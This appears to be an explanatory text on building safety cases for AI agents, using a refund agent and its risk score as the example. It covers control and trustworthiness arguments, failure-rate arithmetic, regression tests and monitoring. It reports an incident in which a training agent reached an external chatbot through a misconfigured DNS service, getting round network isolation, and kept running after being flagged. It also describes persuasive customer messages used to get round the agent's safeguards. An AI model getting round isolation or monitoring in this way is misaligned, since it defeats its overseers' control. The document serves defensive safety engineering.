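Britain introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. The car industry, healthcare and high-rise building have since adopted them, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). In a safety case, a claim is a statement about the system, such as "the agent never pays a claim that scores above 0.7". The evidence might be a test result, a code review or a design record. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and it is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise one AI safety case for claiming that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack and listing evidence without explaining how it supports the claim.

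A developer could make the same mistake with a state variable. A result such as "lowering the score from 0.9 to 0.2 cut escalations by 30 percentage points" is evidence, but it takes several further steps to conclude that the agent is safe to run unsupervised.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted the method to advanced AI. Applied to the refund agent, their six steps are:

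1. Describe the whole system and the decision, which here is to let the agent pay without supervision.
2. Name the unacceptable outcomes, such as paying a fraudulent claim.
3. Justify the assumptions about the setting, for example that customers can't edit the carrier's record.
4. Divide the system into parts: the scoring code, the model and the payment tool.
5. Estimate how likely each part is to cause an unacceptable outcome by itself.
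6. Do the same for combinations of parts.

A diagram connects each claim to the smaller claims beneath it, and developers can assign a probability to each. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe and recommend stricter limits for worse outcomes. A shop that stands to lose 400 dollars per failure can accept a much higher failure rate.

Two types of safety argument correspond to the two routes from a variable to an action. In a control argument, the developer claims that restrictions around the system prevent it from causing the harm, which suits an enforced score. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model could cause the harm but consistently behaves well. A developer who relies on an advisory score is making this second argument, so they have to show that the model's good behaviour will continue outside the tests.

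Feakins and colleagues object that most AI safety cases cover only the finished system. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and passing the final tests is only part of the evidence. In the refund shop, the safety case should also include the decision to calculate the score from the carrier's record instead of letting the model write it.

AI companies had only begun to work this way by late 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and accepted that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. According to 卜's Chinese news report on the guidelines, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a second person looks for flaws in the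 case and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. Any of the senior leaders reviewing the case can veto the run.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, organises the company's safeguards as defence in depth, with several layers of protection that back one another up. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes how this works. Reviewers assess both the model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't think training a model to behave well can yet prevent harm by itself.

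### The refund claim in five parts

The word "whenever" in the developer's sentence allows no exceptions, so one payment to a fraudster would refute the claim, and no number of tests could prove it. The developer should state a rate instead. The developer should also define "dangerous" without mentioning the score, because otherwise the score will be accurate by definition.

The sentence then depends on five smaller claims.

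| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The risk value is accurate | Scores for claims that investigators classified without seeing the score | Frauds among the low-scored claims |
| The value steers the action | The same claims run with high, low and scrambled scores | A scrambled line that works as well as the real score |
| No bypass overrides it | Determined attempts to get a high-scored claim paid | One repeatable way of doing so |
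| The result holds in deployment | Tests on a random sample of real claims, and monitoring of live ones | A change in the claims or in how hard people try to cheat |
| It still holds after an update | The affected tests, rerun on the new version | An untested change to the model, prompt or scaffold |

The shop's records can make the score look more accurate than it is. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and the score is high on 1,900 of them and low on everything else. If employees investigate only high-scored claims, they will never see the 100 frauds that the score missed. To estimate how many it missed, the shop has to investigate some low-scored claims at random. If it audited 300 of the 8,100 low-scored claims, it would find about four frauds and estimate that the score missed 108 in total. But with so few cases, the 95% interval for the share of frauds that the score misses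 runs from about 1.5% to 13%. The shop would need a larger audit to support a figure of 5%.

A safety case that relies on a score to steer an agent needs both the escalation rate at high scores and the size of the score's effect. An agent that escalates 65% of claims when they are marked high and 35% of the same claims when they are marked low responds strongly to the score, but it still pays 35% of the claims marked high. An agent that escalates 99% under either score is much safer, but the developer can't attribute that safety to the score. The model's own rating of an action's risk can't replace either measurement, because models often rate an action as risky and then take it.

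A bypass defeats the claim only if it leads to payment despite a high score. A bypass that leads the agent to escalate a fraud with a low score makes the system safer. Testers should therefore look for routes to payment, including persuasive customer messages, misleading notes and other tools, such as the one that issues store credit.

Testers may not try enough inputs to find those that make an agent ignore a state variable. Clymer and colleagues warn that users may collectively put far more effort into getting around a model's safeguards than its evaluators did. Suppose one wording in 2,000 persuades the agent to pay despite a high score. Testers who try 500 wordings at random have a 22% chance of finding one that works, while customers who try 10,000 have a 99% chance.

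Even without attackers, the mix of claims can change. Suppose the agent fails to escalate 1% of dangerous claims about parcels but 12% of those about digital gift cards, which the shop has just started selling. If gift cards make up 5% of the dangerous claims in the test, the overall failure rate is 1.55%. If they make up 40% once the agent is deployed, the rate rises to 5.4%, although the agent treats each kind of claim as before. Reporting the two rates separately would let the managers anticipate this rise.

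### How the failure rates combine

Suppose the score is below the threshold on 5% of dangerous claims, and the advisory agent ignores 10% of high scores. The share of dangerous claims that it fails to escalate is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.145

or 14.5%. This sum assumes independence, meaning that the agent ignores high scores on dangerous claims no more often than on the claims that gave the 10%. If fraudsters write more persuasive messages than honest customers and get the agent to ignore 30% of their high scores, the total rises to 33.5%. The sum also assumes that the agent has no other reason to escalate. In practice, it might recognise some low-scored frauds from the facts.

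The table shows how many of every 1,000 dangerous claims are not escalated under each of four designs. In two of the designs, the model recognises 60% of the frauds that the score missed.

| Design | Low score, paid | High score, paid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory score, no other route to escalation | 50 | 95 | 145 |
| Advisory score, model also uses the facts | 20 | 95 | 115 |
| Code escalates high scores and pays the rest | 50 | 0 | 50 |
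| Code escalates high scores, model decides the rest | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Enforcement removes the second term of the sum. The best design still uses the model's judgement on claims that the code lets through. Improving the score would help the advisory agent much less. Cutting the score's misses from 5% to 1% would still leave 10.9% of dangerous claims unescalated. These figures exclude the honest claims that a gate would delay.

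The zeros in the table depend on the code being correct. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, examined how thoroughly the developers of ten popular open-source agents test the scaffold code that handles model output. The existing tests ran only 44% of the lines in this code on average, ranging from 5% to 93%. When the researchers planted small faults in the code, the tests caught 34% of them on average. Tests generally covered the code that guards tool calls better than the code that coordinates agents. The researchers' own test generator found 122 bugs in the ten agents, and developers had confirmed 69 when the paper was submitted.

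A safety case that relies on the 0.7 rule needs tests of that rule and of every place that should call it. Untested code may be correct, but if a bug let 2% of high-scored claims through, the third design would fail to escalate 6.9% of dangerous claims instead of 5%.

A rule can also work as written without blocking every route to the behaviour it is meant to prevent. 日本時事新聞 describes a case from September 2026 in which OpenAI's training environment was meant to keep agents off the internet. An agent working on a search task sent questions to an external chatbot through a misconfigured DNS service, which matches internet names to addresses. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then added blocks at two independent layers.

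The refund agent has the same weakness if each tool must check the score itself. A check inside the payment service would cover all the tools that pay through it, including any that developers add later. As 日本時事新聞 explains, OpenAI's system for halting research jobs follows this principle by stopping the model's output in the infrastructure that runs the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. Output also stops if the control system itself fails. The equivalent for the refund agent would be to escalate any claim whose score is missing.

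### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the developer improves the advisory agent and runs it on 300 different dangerous claims with high scores, and it escalates all of them. This doesn't show that it never ignores a high score. If it ignores a share p of them, the probability of a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

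After about 300 trials without a failure, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the agent ignores at most about 1% of high scores. For n trials without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n. Lowering it to 0.1% would take 2,995 such trials. If 5% of dangerous claims don't get a high score, up to about 6% would go unescalated even with the 1% bound (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01).

The formula also requires independent trials. If the developer runs 30 claims ten times each, and the agent always treats the same claim the same way, there are effectively only 30 trials, and the bound rises to 9.5%. The bound can also mislead if the developer chooses which result to report. An agent that ignores 1% of high scores has about a 5% chance of passing a 300-claim test. If the developer makes ten changes to the prompt that have no effect and tests each version on new claims, the chance that at least one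 passes is about 40%. The safety case should therefore list every test, and the developer should test the final version on claims that nobody used while adjusting it.

"No failures" also means only that nobody detected any. *Layer-Isolated Evaluation* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) mentions a companion study of the same food-ordering agent in which a model judge reported no failures in 100 rounds. Human reviewers found 23 real defects in those rounds. The formula would have given an upper bound of about 3% from the judge's result. In the refund shop, it is easy to tell whether the agent escalated a claim, but someone still has to establish which claims were dangerous.

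### When a variable gives false assurance

A decorative variable can change what people do even though it doesn't change the agent's actions. Suppose the shop pays 1,000 claims a week, 40 of them fraudulent. Each week an employee checks 200 payments at random and recovers the money from any frauds, about eight on average. The developer then adds a risk score to the prompt and the dashboard. The managers assume the agent now escalates risky claims, so they cut the weekly check to 20 payments. If the agent ignores the score, it still pays 40 fraudulent claims a week, but the employee now catches fewer than one of them on average. The shop loses about 2,900 dollars more per week than it did without the score.

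The loss in this example comes from the managers' belief that the score controls payments, and the score itself might be perfectly accurate. A written plan can mislead a monitor in the same way. If the monitor approves payments because the plan includes the step "contact the carrier before paying", it will approve some for which the agent never contacted the carrier. The monitor should check for the carrier's reply instead.

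A safety case can itself become decorative if it merely confirms a decision, which safety engineers call "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues think AI safety cases risk this when they aren't part of risk management throughout development. Listing in advance what would defeat each claim offers some protection, because a reviewer can then look for it.

Clymer and colleagues go further, suggesting that reviewers read the safety case alongside a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues reply that risk cases were originally a replacement for safety cases, and that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected them. OpenAI's dissent report is a more modest version of the idea. For the refund agent, a colleague could write a page on how to get a high-scored claim paid, which might be enough to draw attention to the store credit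 tool.

### A record for people

Even a score that the agent ignores can be useful. In the first row of the table of designs, the agent pays 95 high-scored frauds per 1,000 dangerous claims. A nightly search for "score above 0.7, paid" would find all 95, and an employee could try to recover the money. The search would also return honest claims with high scores, but the employee could leave those alone, whereas a gate would have delayed their payment. The search wouldn't find the 50 frauds with low scores.

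The score also helps explain a failure afterwards. If the shop pays a fraudulent claim that scored 0.9, the score was right and the agent didn't act on it. If the claim scored 0.2, the scoring code needs checking. According to 卜, OpenAI's guidelines similarly require tamper-proof records of what agents do in training, evaluation and internal use, so that investigators can trace problems later. Under the guidelines, researchers should also investigate the causes of serious incidents with targeted ablations or resampling, so the records are a starting point for experiments.

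For this purpose, the safety case has to show that the score is accurate and that the scaffold stores its value from the moment of decision somewhere the agent can't alter it. The safety case should state that the score is a record, and it doesn't have to show that the score steers the agent. It shouldn't count the nightly search as prevention, because the money has already left by the time the search runs. That delay may be acceptable for a refund the shop can reverse, but not for an irreversible bank transfer.

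A score that code calculated from the carrier's record is better documentation than a reason the model wrote for its decision. The score shows what information the scaffold had, whereas the model may not have acted on the reason it wrote.

### Retesting after a change

Different updates put different parts of the safety case in doubt. A new kind of fraud affects the score's accuracy but not the agent's response to a given score. A new model affects steering and bypasses, and also accuracy if the model writes the score. Rewording the prompt can change steering even when the risk line stays the same. A change to the scaffold might stop the line from reaching the model, or add a tool that the 0.7 rule doesn't cover. The 300 clean trials apply only to the version the developer tested. They provide no bound for a new model, because the effect of a scaffold component can reverse from one model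 to another.

Live tests are slow, but a developer can test deterministic scaffold code after every change. Zhang, Wang and Lei built a regression harness for an agent that takes food and drink orders. A regression harness is a set of tests that checks whether something that used to work has stopped working. They divided the agent's code into layers, including escalation, safety checks and prompt assembly, and wrote separate tests for each. The baseline has 238 cases in 23 groups. None calls a model, and 225 run in 2.4 seconds, whereas a typical live conversation with the agent takes 73 seconds.

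The harness compares each group with a stored baseline and blocks any change that lowers a group's pass rate. To show why the groups matter, the researchers broke one layer at a time. When they changed the escalation code so that it never escalated, the overall pass rate fell only from 100% to 95.4%. A team that accepted anything above 95% would have released an agent that couldn't escalate. The fault was obvious in the escalation group, where 8 of the 16 cases failed. The other 8 presumably passed because they shouldn't be escalated.

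The harness also reports a group with no tests as "uncovered" instead of giving it 100%. Four groups had this label, including memory and the choice of tools. A safety case needs to label untested parts in the same way, because passing tests on other parts are not evidence about them.

For the refund agent, the cases could check that:

- a score of 0.71 leads to escalation and a score of 0.70 doesn't
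- a missing score leads to escalation
- a score of 0.9 blocks store credit as well as payment
- the prompt contains the current claim's score and not the previous one's

Each test should start from a clean state. In the food-ordering agent, an order from one round of tests carried over into the next and caused failures unrelated to the code under test. In the refund agent, a high score left over from an earlier claim could make a broken test pass.

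These tests can confirm that the model receives "risk: 0.9", but not that it responds to the value. They therefore cover most of what must be tested for an enforced rule, but only the first step for an advisory variable. Zhang and colleagues also chose the faults themselves, so it is not yet known how well the harness catches faults that nobody anticipated.

Past failures are a good source of further tests. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records an agent's run and replays it, taking some steps from the recording and running the new code for others. If the refund agent once paid a high-scored claim through the store credit tool, the developer could replay the model's recorded request against the new gate and check that the gate blocks it. In a benchmark of six recorded failures with simulated model calls, such tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code every time.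 Because the replayed model call is fixed, these tests don't show what a new model would request.

When the model or prompt changes, the developer has to rerun the live tests, first comparing high, low and scrambled scores and then searching for bypasses. Old claims are useful for a paired comparison of the two versions, but the developer needs fresh claims for the new bound.

Some changes happen without an update, so the shop also needs to decide in advance what would suspend the safety case. Clymer and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring by auditors, who can withdraw approval if new evidence undermines the case. OpenAI's guidelines call for a plan to pause all affected training runs when someone finds a problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw. For the refund agent, the triggers could be a paid claim with a score above 0.7, an audit that finds more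 missed frauds than the case allows, or a new product the tests didn't cover. Until the developer deals with the problem and repeats the affected tests, the scaffold could send every claim to an employee.
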